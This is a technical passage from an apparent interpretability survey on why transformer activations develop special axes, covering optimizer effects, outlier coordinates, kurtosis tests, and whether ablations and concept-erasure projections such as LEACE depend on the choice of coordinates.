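Real training can violate the proof's conditions. Independent Gaussian starting weights with equal variance are rotation-symmetric, but *Do Words Matter?* (2026) points out that uniformly distributed weights are not exactly rotation-symmetric. For example, two weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 fill a square, whose corners are further from the center than its sides. The paper also shows that weight decay, which penalizes the sum of squared weights, does not break this symmetry.

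Normalization gains are a more serious problem. A researcher can fold them into the next weight matrices after training, but during training they are separate weights, one per coordinate. A rotated network would need a full matrix in their place. The proof therefore requires normalization with one shared gain or no gain.

The map R also has to be orthogonal. If an invertible map B preserves the loss, differentiation gives ∇L(Bθ) = B⁻ᵀ∇L(θ). Gradients transform by B⁻ᵀ because they are linear functionals, while weight updates are displacements and transform by B. These two maps are equal only when B is orthogonal. Gradient descent uses the Euclidean inner product to convert gradients into updates, so it has a preferred inner product but no preferred axes.

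### Adam's first step

Most language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second, plus a tiny constant ε, and multiplies the result by the learning rate. On the first step, after Adam corrects for starting both averages at zero, they equal the current gradient and its square. Adam then divides each weight's gradient by its absolute value, which leaves only the sign.

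Suppose two weights have the gradient (3,1). Ignoring the learning rate and the minus sign, gradient descent takes the step (3,1), while Adam takes the step (1,1). Now rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees. The gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83), and Adam again takes the step (1,1). Rotating this step back gives (1.41, 0), so the second weight does not move. Gradient descent's step, rotated back, is still (3,1).

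Singh (2026) proves in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that an update rule fails to commute with rotations whenever it applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the gradient separately. Adam, RMSProp (which also divides by a running average of squared gradients) and Adafactor all fail to commute with rotations. Gradient descent does commute with them, as does Muon, a newer optimizer that works on each weight matrix as a whole.

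Adam does commute with signed permutations, since reordering the gradient's entries or flipping their signs does the same to the step. The proof above therefore still applies to these maps if the starting distribution and the architecture are also symmetric under them. Adam may make some coordinates special, but coordinate 12 is no more likely to become special than coordinate 700, so we can't use a special coordinate's index in one run to predict its index in another.

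Failing to commute with rotations makes special axes possible. Whether they arise, and how strongly, is a matter for experiment.

### Outlier coordinates and the kurtosis test

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied the large coordinates in a language model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 dimensions. They first defined an outlier as any activation with an absolute value above 6, following earlier work by Tim Dettmers. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates produced outliers on a test batch of 128 texts. If features pointed in arbitrary directions, each would contribute only about 1/√1280, or 3 percent, of its size to any one coordinate.

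A threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so they chose a more general measure, kurtosis. They took the activation vector for one token, treated its 1,280 entries as a sample, and divided the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean by the square of the variance. They then averaged the result over many tokens. This differs from the kurtosis in independent component analysis, which describes how one coordinate varies across inputs. They also did not subtract 3, so a Gaussian distribution scores 3.

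The baseline kurtosis for a representation without special axes is 3, the kurtosis of a Gaussian. One can draw a random direction by filling a vector with independent Gaussian numbers and rescaling it to length one, so the coordinates of a feature with a random direction look like a Gaussian sample. An activation is a weighted sum of such features, and a sum of independent Gaussian variables is Gaussian, so the activation's coordinates look Gaussian too.

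The baseline does not depend on this picture of features. A uniformly random rotation sends any fixed vector to a random point on a sphere. If we ignore the small correction for the mean, the expected kurtosis of its coordinates is 3d/(d + 2), which is 2.995 for 1,280 dimensions.

A few large coordinates can greatly increase the kurtosis. If 1,280 coordinates are standard Gaussian and 20 is added to one of them, the kurtosis is about 75. If 6 is added instead, it is only about 4.

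Elhage and colleagues found kurtosis far above 3 across the layers of their model. When they applied a fixed random rotation to the same activations, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3, so the high values were specific to the original axes.

### Ruling out normalization and rounding

They first suspected LayerNorm, whose mean subtraction and separate gains depend on the choice of axes. They trained a model with a replacement that skips the mean subtraction and has a single gain, so it treats every set of orthogonal axes alike. This model performed as well as the original, and its activations were at least as heavy-tailed, so LayerNorm was not needed to produce the outliers.

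The second possible cause was rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and adding a large number to a small one loses digits of the small one, so a network might benefit from keeping large features on separate coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the residual stream of the finished model with the replacement normalization. The test loss was 3.02 before the rotation, and it changed by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds. The finished model therefore performed about as well when its outliers were no longer aligned with individual coordinates.

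Rounding could still matter during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in:

- In the shared-rotation model, every read from the stream applied one rotation and every write applied its inverse. The layers computed in one set of axes and stored their results in another.
- In the independent-rotations model, each read and write had its own rotation, so no two layers used the same axes.

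Both models reached essentially the same loss as the original, and their residual streams had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. In the shared-rotation model, however, the heavy tails reappeared when the activations were rotated back into the axes the layers used. In the independent-rotations model, the tails were only slightly heavy in the layers' own axes, mostly in early layers. Elhage and colleagues conclude that the outliers emerge when all layers work in the same axes and reinforce one another.

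The shared-rotation result follows from algebra if rounding has no effect. With a normalization that is unaffected by rotations, this model is the original model with its stream written in other coordinates, and it trains identically apart from rounding. If rounding in the stream had caused the outliers, they should have followed the stream's axes. Instead, they followed the axes of the stored weights, which are the ones Adam uses.

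This left Adam as the strongest remaining source of axis dependence that they knew of, but they did not train a model with a different optimizer. They only suspect Adam, and say that an unidentified mechanism could be responsible. They also consider their case against rounding strong but not conclusive.

### Replacing the optimizer

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, ran the missing comparison on GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. The models in the next table have one shared gain in each normalization layer, no biases, and a modified softmax that adds 1 to its denominator, which lets an attention head attend to nothing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

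| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The two SGD models trained for eight times as many steps as the others. Without momentum, SGD still produced a much worse model, so its low kurtosis might reflect how little it had learned. But SGD with momentum had the lowest perplexity in the table and also had a kurtosis near 3, so low kurtosis is not limited to poorly trained models. RMSProp produced outliers without using momentum, which suggests that dividing by a running average of squared gradients, as it does, is enough to cause them.

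OrthoAdam, the optimizer that Kaul and colleagues propose, multiplies each gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, applies Adam's rule to the result, and rotates the step back. As in the example with the gradient (3,1), the resulting step differs from Adam's. OrthoAdam still favors certain directions in the space of weights, but they are random and unrelated to the coordinates of the residual stream. In GPT-2 models with 1.4 billion parameters, combining OrthoAdam with the modified softmax lowered the kurtosis on tokens after the first from 352 to 3.0, while perplexity stayed about the same.

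Changing the architecture brought the outliers back even with OrthoAdam. Kurtosis rose to 381 with separate gains in RMSNorm, to 188 with LayerNorm and to 323 with ordinary softmax. The first two results fit the proof, which excludes separate gains. The third is puzzling because softmax receives only dot products of queries and keys, so it has no access to the stream's axes.

The choice of orthogonal matrices may explain it. If they were uniformly random over all the entries of each weight matrix, the distribution of trained weights would be rotation-symmetric with any softmax, because rotating the weights would be equivalent to drawing different orthogonal matrices. But the orthogonal matrix for a single 768×768 weight matrix would have about 350 billion entries, so any practical version must use more structured rotations, which could still partly favor the original axes.

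The first token of a text behaves differently from the rest, and averaging kurtosis over all positions would hide the difference. In a longer-trained GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters, the modified softmax alone lowered the first token's kurtosis from 515 to 175 but left that of the other tokens at about 144. OrthoAdam alone lowered the other tokens' kurtosis from 142 to 20 but left the first token's at 446. Used together, they lowered both values to 10 or below.

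### Why the architecture matters too

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) measures how much the optimizer and the architecture each contribute. It defines kurtosis differently, by taking each coordinate's root mean square over all inputs and then comparing the fourth and second powers of these values across coordinates. This kurtosis is 1 when all coordinates have the same root mean square, so the paper's figures cannot be compared with the baseline of 3.

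The models had 125 million parameters and were trained with either AdamW or SOAP, an optimizer that applies Adam's rule in axes derived from the gradients. Because these axes rotate with the weights, SOAP at least approximately commutes with rotations. Some models used a standard transformer block, and others used a block without ordinary normalization layers. The second block shrinks the output of each attention and MLP step and normalizes only queries and keys.

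| Kurtosis, minimum 1 | AdamW | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard block | 61.4 | 5.1 |
| Block without ordinary normalization | 12.0 | 1.2 |

Either change removed most of the outliers. He et al. conclude that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalization layers and optimizers that scale each weight separately. Lower learning rates and a larger ε also reduced outliers. When ε is large, Adam divides all gradients by nearly the same number, so it behaves more like gradient descent with momentum. With ε = 10, for example, Adam's first step on the gradient (3, 1) is (0.23, 0.09), which points in nearly the same direction as the gradient.

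Normalization contributes even when it treats all directions alike. He and colleagues partly explain this by how similar the activations for different inputs are. Suppose two inputs both have the activation (1,1). The two coordinates have equal size, so this kurtosis is 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes both activations to (1.41, 0), and the kurtosis rises to 2, the maximum for two coordinates. The inner product of the two activations is 2 in both cases.

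When activations are scaled to a fixed overall size, the squared inner products between the activations for all pairs of inputs add up to a multiple of the kurtosis plus a term for correlations between coordinates. A rotation can change how this total is split between the two parts, but not the total itself. The total is large when inputs have similar activations, and the optimizer affects how much of it is kurtosis. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained with AdamW, the layer with the worst outliers also had the most similar activations across inputs. As He and colleagues acknowledge, this does not prove that similar activations raise the kurtosis, because the whole increase in the total could come from correlations between coordinates.

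*Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) applies the same identity to image compression. It argues that Adam concentrates the total in the kurtosis while SOAP spreads it over correlations. It also bounds how much one small SOAP step can raise the kurtosis, but this doesn't establish what happens over a full training run.

### Training a large model without outliers

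Engineers want to avoid outliers because they interfere with quantization, which stores each activation and weight in a few bits. One huge value stretches the range so much that ordinary values round to nearly zero. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) set out to prevent outliers in a model with 1.4 billion parameters.

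They replaced Adam with Muon. Muon averages gradients over time to get a matrix with singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, then replaces it with approximately UVᵀ, which gives every direction the same size. Multiplying the gradient matrix by an orthogonal matrix Q changes UΣVᵀ to QUΣVᵀ and Muon's step to QUVᵀ. The step rotates in the same way as the gradient, so Muon commutes with rotations.

Muon alone was not enough. After training on 100 billion tokens, the models had these values of excess kurtosis, for which the baseline is zero:

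| Training method | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon for all layers, including the embeddings | 361.35 |
| Full recipe | 0.04 |

The embeddings here are the token embedding and the final readout matrix. Applying Muon to them slows training, so the full recipe trains them with Adam. Using Adam only on the embeddings was evidently enough to produce large outliers throughout the network. The recipe also adds a trainable matrix next to each embedding to spread outliers over many coordinates, and it gives each normalization layer a single gain. Two partial versions of the recipe had excess kurtosis of 67 and 703, so the changes work best together.

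The full recipe changes both the optimizer and the architecture, so its success cannot be credited to Muon alone, as *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) also notes. Comparing the first two rows of the table suggests that replacing Adam in most layers does little if other sources of axis dependence remain.

Park and colleagues (2025) then trained the full version on a trillion tokens. With 4-bit quantization, it averaged 35.7 across ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. Its attention heads still focused heavily on a few tokens, a pattern that some researchers had blamed for outliers. This supports the view that ordinary attention does not necessarily cause outliers when the rest of the training treats directions alike.

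Given the proof, changing the optimizer late should help less. A pretrained model's weights may already favor some axes, in which case fine-tuning does not start from a rotation-symmetric distribution. An optimizer that commutes with rotations does not tend to remove that preference. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Muon with Adam in fine-tuning on eight benchmarks. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four, slightly lower with Adam on two, and effectively tied on the other two.

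### Whether Adam benefits from its axes

Outliers show that Adam's axes affect activations. Other experiments test whether training goes better in those axes. Maes and colleagues computed gradients as usual, rotated them, used Adam to compute a step from the rotated gradients, and rotated the step back. They varied which weights the rotation mixed. A global rotation mixed all the weights in the network, a layer-wise rotation mixed only weights in the same layer, and an output-wise rotation mixed only weights leading to the same neuron.

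The global rotation slowed training by 16 percent for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and by 96 percent for a transformer that classifies images, but it barely affected ResNet-50. Layer-wise rotations slowed training less than global ones, and output-wise rotations did not slow it. Adam trained GPT-2 even faster in axes taken from the singular value decomposition of each layer's gradients, so the ordinary axes help Adam but are not the best available.

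These results are consistent with the finding of Elhage and colleagues that rotating the residual stream does not hurt training. With their rotations, Adam still updated each layer's weights in ordinary coordinates, whereas a global rotation mixes weights from different layers. The slowdown under global rotation shows that Adam exploits some structure in the arrangement of individual weights, but it is not evidence that single coordinates of the stream are useful.

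Adam's axes can also affect which function a network learns. Singh tested this with pairs of small transformers trained on addition modulo 47. Both models in a pair started out computing the same function, but one had a random rotation applied to the queries and keys of each attention head. Both were then trained on the same data in the same order. For comparison, other pairs started with weights that differed by about 10⁻⁷, to show how far numerical noise alone would drive two models apart.

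With SGD, the rotated pairs stayed as close as the noise pairs. With Adam, the outputs of the rotated pairs differed after one step by about 10,000 times as much as those of the noise pairs. By the end of training, the matrices that determine their attention scores were 56 percent apart. Rotating the queries and keys cannot change these matrices, so the initial rotation had led the two networks to learn different attention functions, even though it did not change their outputs at the start.

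The experiment does not measure whether features line up with the axes. Also, some differences between Adam and gradient descent are not due to the axes. On a separate task of reconstructing a matrix from incomplete measurements, Singh compared Adam with a version that uses one step scale for all weights. A third version keeps different scales but commutes with rotations. Switching from Adam to this version closed only about 30 percent of the gap, and the rest came from the unequal step sizes.

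### A special direction that kurtosis misses

Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam deliberately built a special direction into attention in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026). They added random vectors to every query and value, drawing new ones for each training batch and never training them. The vectors added to queries had an average of 0.5 in every coordinate, so a key that points along (1, 1, …, 1) receives a higher score from every query, and one that points the opposite way receives a lower score.

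The models learned to use this direction. In models trained with an optimizer called Energy Conserving Descent, the keys most aligned with it had an average cosine of 0.73 across heads, compared with 0.49 in models without the added vectors. In one head, the tokens with the highest cosines included "Considering" and "Given", and those with the lowest were word fragments such as "oll". This direction's function is known, unlike an outlier coordinate's, because its effect on attention follows from the architecture.

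Breaking the symmetry lowered the validation loss for three optimizers, including SGD with momentum (from 3.84 to 3.67) and SOAP (from 3.49 to 3.33). For AdamW, which already breaks the symmetry, the loss rose from 3.38 to 3.53. These are the best results from only two seeds per optimizer. The largest gain, for Energy Conserving Descent, shrank from about 0.5 to 0.03 when Silverstein and colleagues changed the activation function in the MLP blocks.

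The kurtosis test would not find this direction. A component along (1, 1, …, 1) adds the same number to every coordinate, and subtracting the mean removes it. If the rest of the key looks Gaussian across coordinates, the kurtosis is 3.

### Testing a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. To check one for special axes, a researcher doesn't need to know which optimizer produced it:

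1. Choose a reading point where the architecture allows rotations, and take the activations before any normalization gain. Where the architecture already distinguishes the axes, as after ReLU, there is nothing to test.
2. Run varied text through the model. Compute the kurtosis across coordinates for each token separately, and average over tokens. Report the first token of each text separately.
3. Multiply the same activations by a random orthogonal matrix and compute the average again. Repeat this with about ten matrices.
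4. Compare the original value with the range of rotated values.
5. If the original lies outside the range, remove the few largest coordinates and repeat the comparison on those that remain.

Several rotations are necessary because tokens are not independent samples. For one random direction in 1,280 dimensions, kurtosis varies around 3 with a standard deviation of about 0.14. If all tokens share a large common component, a single rotation shifts their kurtosis values together, and averaging over more tokens doesn't reduce the error. The rotated values should center near 3 in any model. If they don't, the code probably has a mistake.

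| Original value | What it shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Above the rotated range | some coordinates are unusually large, so some axes are special | whether the other axes are special |
| Below the rotated range | coordinates are more equal in size than in a random direction, so the axes are special | which axes matter, and why |
| Within the rotated range | no sign of special axes on this measure | whether special axes or directions exist that kurtosis misses |

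The fifth step matters because one coordinate can raise the kurtosis to 75 while the other 1,279 remain as arbitrary as before. High kurtosis for the whole vector is therefore no evidence about any coordinate other than the outliers.

A kurtosis below 3 is also informative. If every coordinate is 1 or −1, in equal numbers, the kurtosis is 1. A rotation would raise it to about 3, so these axes are special even though none has an outlier.

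Elhage and colleagues point out that a kurtosis of 3 does not rule out special axes. The kurtosis would also be 3 if each coordinate carried its own feature and the features were independent and Gaussian with equal variance. They consider this unlikely because they expect many features to be zero on most inputs. A mixture of a few large coordinates and many nearly equal ones could also average out to 3.

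Neither result shows what a coordinate means. Kaul and colleagues found outliers in the same coordinates whatever the text, and they suspect that these coordinates are a by-product of the optimizer and match no meaningful feature of the input. A coordinate that never varied would carry no information about the text, but one that is large on every token can still vary in an informative way, so its meaning has to be tested like that of any other neuron.

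## Ablating and projecting without depending on the coordinates

To test whether a network uses a feature, researchers remove it from the activations and measure how the output changes. The result describes the function the network computes only if the same removal has the same effect after the network is rewritten in different coordinates.

### The conjugation test

Let T be an intervention that replaces an activation h with T(h), and let a rewriting turn every h into Ah. A researcher who repeats the whole recipe on the rewritten network, including any fitting, gets an intervention T′. The later weights of the rewritten network undo A, so they respond to T′(Ah) exactly as the original weights respond to A⁻¹T′(Ah). The two experiments agree on every input if this vector equals T(h), which means that

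T′ = ATA⁻¹.

This is called the conjugation test because the right side is the conjugate of T by A. Yao and colleagues require any procedure to give the same result whether the coordinates are changed before or after it, and the test applies this requirement to interventions.

The standard way to remove a direction u is orthogonal projection, which replaces h with h − u(u·h)/(u·u). In the running example, it turns (2,3) into (0,3), and the output falls from 5 to 3. After the change of coordinates A, the activation is (5,3) and u is still (1,0), so the same formula gives (0,3). But the rewritten readout is (1,0), so the output falls to 0. Multiplying (0,3) by A⁻¹ gives (−3,3), the equivalent activation in the original network. The second projection subtracted 5, the sum of both features, although the first feature was only 2.

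In the original coordinates, the second projection subtracts u(m·h)/(m·u) from h, where m = AᵀAu. It agrees with the first projection only if m is a multiple of u. This holds for every u when A is a scalar multiple of an orthogonal map, so orthogonal projection passes the test on a residual stream with RMSNorm. Orthogonal projection generally fails the test for keys, for values and for directions that mix several hidden units of a ReLU layer.

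### Separating the direction from the reading

Orthogonal projection uses u both as the displacement to remove and as the functional that measures how much to remove. The repair is to choose the two separately. Given a displacement r and a functional w, with w·r not zero, replace h with

h − r(w·h)/(w·r).

This is an oblique projection. A rewriting multiplies h and r by A and turns w into A⁻ᵀw, so w·h and w·r keep their values. The subtracted vector is therefore also multiplied by A, and the projection passes the test for every invertible A.

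In the running example, let r be u = (1,0) and let w be (1,0), the functional that returns the first feature. The projection turns (2,3) into (0,3). After A, r is still (1,0), but w is (1,−1), which has the value 2 at (5,3). The projection then turns (5,3) into (3,3), which A⁻¹ takes back to (0,3), so both networks now output 3.

Different choices of w give different interventions. With w = (1,c), the projection turns (2,3) into (−3c,3), and the output becomes 3 − 3c. The choice matters for the network's later layers, whose weights stay fixed, but it doesn't affect what a newly fitted linear probe can recover. If P₁ and P₂ remove the same r using different functionals, P₁h differs from h by a multiple of r, which P₂ deletes, so P₂P₁h = P₂h. P₁h and P₂h are therefore linear functions of each other.

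Sparse autoencoders also use separate vectors for reading a feature and removing it. The encoder computes the amount of the feature, and the decoder gives the direction to subtract. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) write zero ablation as subtracting the amount times the decoder direction. Yao and colleagues show that one can transform the encoder and decoder along with the activations so that every amount stays the same. Ablation with an existing autoencoder therefore doesn't depend on the coordinates. Ablation generally does depend on them if a new autoencoder is trained in each coordinate system, because the training loss depends on Euclidean lengths.

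### Deriving the LEACE projection

Belrose and colleagues (2023) derived least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), a method for choosing both r and w from labeled data. It removes a concept such as gender so that linear predictors can no longer detect it. For a concept with two classes, let δ be the difference between the classes' mean activations, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix, which we assume is invertible.

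1. The goal is that no linear predictor beats the best constant one under any convex loss. Belrose and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the class means are equal. Replacing every activation with its class mean cannot raise a linear predictor's expected convex loss, and if the means are equal, the predictor then gives one constant answer. If the means differ, a linear score can lower the cross-entropy loss.
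2. A map h → Ph + b changes the difference between the means to Pδ. Erasure therefore requires Pδ = 0.
3. Among these maps, LEACE chooses the one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance. The best b keeps the overall mean in place, so the map subtracts E(h − μ), where E = I − P and Eδ = δ. Row i of E, written eᵢ, must satisfy eᵢ·δ = δᵢ, and it adds eᵢᵀΣeᵢ to the mean squared change.
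4. Let w = Σ⁻¹δ. The row wδᵢ/(w·δ) meets the constraint, and any other row that does so differs from it by a vector e with e·δ = 0. Since eᵀΣw = e·δ = 0, adding e only increases the cost, by eᵀΣe. Every row of the best E is therefore a multiple of w.

The resulting map is

h − δ(w·(h − μ))/(w·δ), with w = Σ⁻¹δ.

This is an oblique projection around the mean. Its direction is the difference between the class means, and its functional is proportional to the weights of an unpenalized least-squares probe for the concept.

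A rewriting turns δ into Aδ and Σ into AΣAᵀ, so w becomes (A⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹A⁻¹)Aδ = A⁻ᵀw, as the test requires. Constant shifts cancel in δ and in h − μ. Belrose and colleagues also prove that the same eraser minimizes the change under every inner product. Euclidean distance after applying A is the distance under another inner product before applying it, so the recipe must give the same eraser in both coordinate systems.

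Suppose the two features of the running example vary independently with mean zero and variance one, and the classes differ only in their average amount of the first feature. Then δ points along (1,0) both before and after applying A. But A changes the covariance from the identity to [[2,1],[1,1]], so w changes from (1,0) to (1,−1), the functional required in the earlier calculation.

### What earlier projections remove

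Belrose and colleagues use four equally likely points to show the advantage of an oblique projection. The points (1,2) and (−1,0) belong to one class, and (1,0) and (−1,−2) to the other. The class means are (0,1) and (0,−1), and h₂ − h₁ equals 1 for the first class and −1 for the second.

Mean Projection, an earlier method, orthogonally projects out the difference between the means. Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP) fits a linear classifier, orthogonally projects out the direction of its weights, and repeats. The table shows all three methods applied to these points.

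| Method | Direction removed | Functional | (h₁, h₂) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Projection | (0,1) | (0,1) | (h₁, 0) |
| INLP, first round | (−1,1) | (−1,1) | both coordinates equal (h₁ + h₂)/2 |
| LEACE | (0,1) | (−1,1) | (h₁, h₁) |

Mean Projection and LEACE both make the class means equal, but the mean squared change is 2 for Mean Projection and 1 for LEACE. INLP treats the classifier's weights as a displacement, although they are a functional. After its first round, the class means are (0.5,0.5) and (−0.5,−0.5), so the label is still partly predictable, and a second round would delete everything that remains.

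The same differences appeared in BERT, an early language model. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from its last-layer embeddings of short biographies. LEACE, which removed a single dimension, was the only method to reduce gender prediction to chance with a small edit. RLACE, an adversarial method that uses gradient descent, came close but took about 100 times as long. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted each person's profession from the embeddings fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent.

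They also erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from one BERT layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, yet a classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17, the number of independent differences between 18 class means. INLP damaged word prediction most at layer 6, and LEACE at layer 11. The two methods would therefore lead a researcher to different conclusions about which layer relies on parts of speech, although removing hundreds of dimensions could cause damage by itself.

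### Erasing a concept at every layer

Belrose and colleagues then erased part-of-speech information from the input to every transformer block. Erasing at one layer changes the activations at the next, so they fitted the erasers in order, each on activations that the previous ones had altered. They compared LEACE with spectral attribute removal (SAL), which extends Mean Projection to several classes, and with removing random subspaces of the same size. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text. The last column is the loss of a model that uses only token frequencies.

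| Model | Unchanged | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
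| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

At the first layer, SAL and LEACE delete the same directions and differ only in how they compute the amount to subtract and in whether they preserve the mean. These differences, repeated at every layer, led SAL to raise the loss of the LLaMA models by 1.2 to 1.5 bits per byte more than LEACE did. Belrose and colleagues point out that if they had used only SAL, they would have overestimated how much the models depend on parts of speech.

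They take the LEACE figures as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. But in three of the four Pythia models, the loss after LEACE is higher than that of a model that ignores context. Losing grammatical information can't account for this, so the erasers must also have moved the activations into states that the later layers handle badly. The random subspaces are a weak control for this damage because they probably contain much less of the activations' variance than the differences between class means do.

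An oblique projection can lengthen vectors, which is one likely source of damage. In the four-point example, LEACE turns (1,0) into (1,1). In early experiments, activations at some layers grew until the computation failed. Belrose and colleagues therefore mixed the LEACE projection with the orthogonal one whenever LEACE alone would have increased the total variance. The mixture still equalizes the class means, but the orthogonal projection and the total variance both depend on the coordinates, so the intervention fails the conjugation test wherever this correction applies.

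### When a correct eraser removes the wrong thing

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what LEACE does when the concept to erase is correlated with a property the user wants to keep. Their main case is chest X-rays, where a chest tube is strongly associated with the diagnosis of a collapsed lung.

In a two-neuron example of the problem, h₁ is 1 for patients with the diagnosis and −1 for the others, and h₂ is 1 for patients with a tube and −1 for the others. Suppose half the patients have the diagnosis, half have a tube, and h₁ = h₂ for 80 percent of patients. The mean of (h₁, h₂) for patients with a tube minus the mean for those without is then (1.2, 2), and LEACE turns (h₁, h₂) into (h₁ − 0.6h₂, 0).

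| Patient | First neuron after LEACE |
|---|---|
| diagnosis and tube | 0.4 |
| diagnosis, no tube | 1.6 |
| tube, no diagnosis | −1.6 |
| neither | −0.4 |

The average is zero with and without a tube, so no linear predictor can detect tubes across all patients. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the neuron still separates those with a tube from those without. The diagnosis is also harder to read if there is any noise, because the gap between the two most common groups has shrunk from 2 to 0.8.

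He, Li and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. If the two labels are associated, an eraser that makes the concept linearly undetectable both in the whole population and within each task group must also remove all linear signal for the task. They propose a version of LEACE that removes the differences between class means within each task group. In the example, it turns (h₁,h₂) into (h₁,0), so the activation contains no information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis implies. On hospital X-rays, this version recovered most of the diagnostic performance that linear classifiers lost with LEACE.

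The BERT experiment may show the same effect. Belrose and colleagues measured how much the classifier's success at recognizing members of a profession differed between men and women. LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the profession classifier on the erased embeddings raised it to 0.158. Gender and profession are associated in the biographies, and equal overall means don't imply equal means within a profession.

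The eraser in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) also uses an oblique projection. It removes the activations' covariance with the concept, and its functional is chosen to keep their covariance with the task the same. By the argument about P₁ and P₂, this can help a classifier that is already in place, but a classifier refitted without a penalty could recover just as much after LEACE.

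None of these projections protects against nonlinear probes. In the table above, the four values of the first neuron are all different, so a nonlinear probe can identify every tube. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) presents a method meant to remove such information too, but the method's objective has no closed-form solution and requires iterative optimization.

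### Which ablations survive which transformations

Researchers often replace part of an activation instead of projecting it away. They may set a neuron to zero, to its mean over a dataset (mean ablation), or to its value on another input (resample ablation). The conjugation test applies to these interventions too, with any invertible transformation in place of A.

Adding a constant to a neuron's activation can change the effect of setting it to zero, but not the effect of replacing it with its mean. The shift doesn't change the effect of resample ablation either, because the replacement value shifts by the same amount.

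Mean ablation fails under nonlinear elementwise transformations because transforming the mean generally doesn't give the mean of the transformed values. In the earlier example of a feature with the values 0, 1 and 2, mean ablation sets the first model's value to 1 but sets the cube in the second model to 3, which corresponds to 1.44 in the first. Resample ablation avoids this because it picks 0, 1 or 8 in the second model, which correspond to 0, 1 and 2 in the first. Replacing a neuron's value with its median would also work here, since cubing preserves order.

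A subspace swap takes two inputs, a base and a source, and replaces part of the base activation with the corresponding part of the source activation. If P projects onto the subspace, the new activation is h_base + P(h_source − h_base). P can be orthogonal or oblique, and an oblique P must transform along with the activations. A whole-layer swap replaces the entire activation.

| Intervention | Constant shift | General linear | Orthogonal | Permutation with scaling | Elementwise | Reason |
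|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a neuron to zero | fails | fails | fails | survives | survives only if zero stays zero | scaling preserves zero, but a shift moves it |
| Set a neuron to its mean | survives | fails | fails | survives | fails | averages follow shifts and scaling, but not curves |
| Resample a neuron | survives | fails | fails | survives | survives | the new value transforms as the old one does |
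| Swap a subspace, orthogonal P | survives | fails | survives | fails | fails | P depends on right angles |
| Swap a subspace, oblique P | survives | survives | survives | survives | fails | subspaces can bend |
| Swap the whole layer | survives | survives | survives | survives | survives | nothing has to be separated |

The first three rows fail under general linear and orthogonal maps because those maps can mix one neuron with others. As an exception to the two subspace rows, the swap also survives permutation with scaling and elementwise transformations if the subspace consists of whole neurons and P leaves the other neurons alone.

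A whole-layer swap passes every test but is the least informative intervention. If all later computation depends only on that layer, swapping it at every token produces the source's output. Swapping it at one token can show where the network carries some information, but not which direction carries it.

Resampling a neuron can still create a state that no input produces. In the earlier example of two ReLU neurons, a dog gives (1,0), a horse (0,1) and a jet (1,1). Replacing the dog's value for the first neuron with the horse's gives (0,0), which none of the three inputs produces.

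### Removing a feature that only correlates with the output

With a fixed autoencoder, the correlation between a feature and an answer's probability is the same in all linear coordinates, but it doesn't determine what ablating the feature will do. Guo and colleagues prove this with two functions that give the same outputs on every natural activation and differ only along a direction in which natural activations never vary. All correlations are therefore the same for both functions, but intervening along that direction changes their outputs differently.

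For example, the model Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that ranked first on a test of statistical association barely changed this probability, while ablating the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it is only an illustration.

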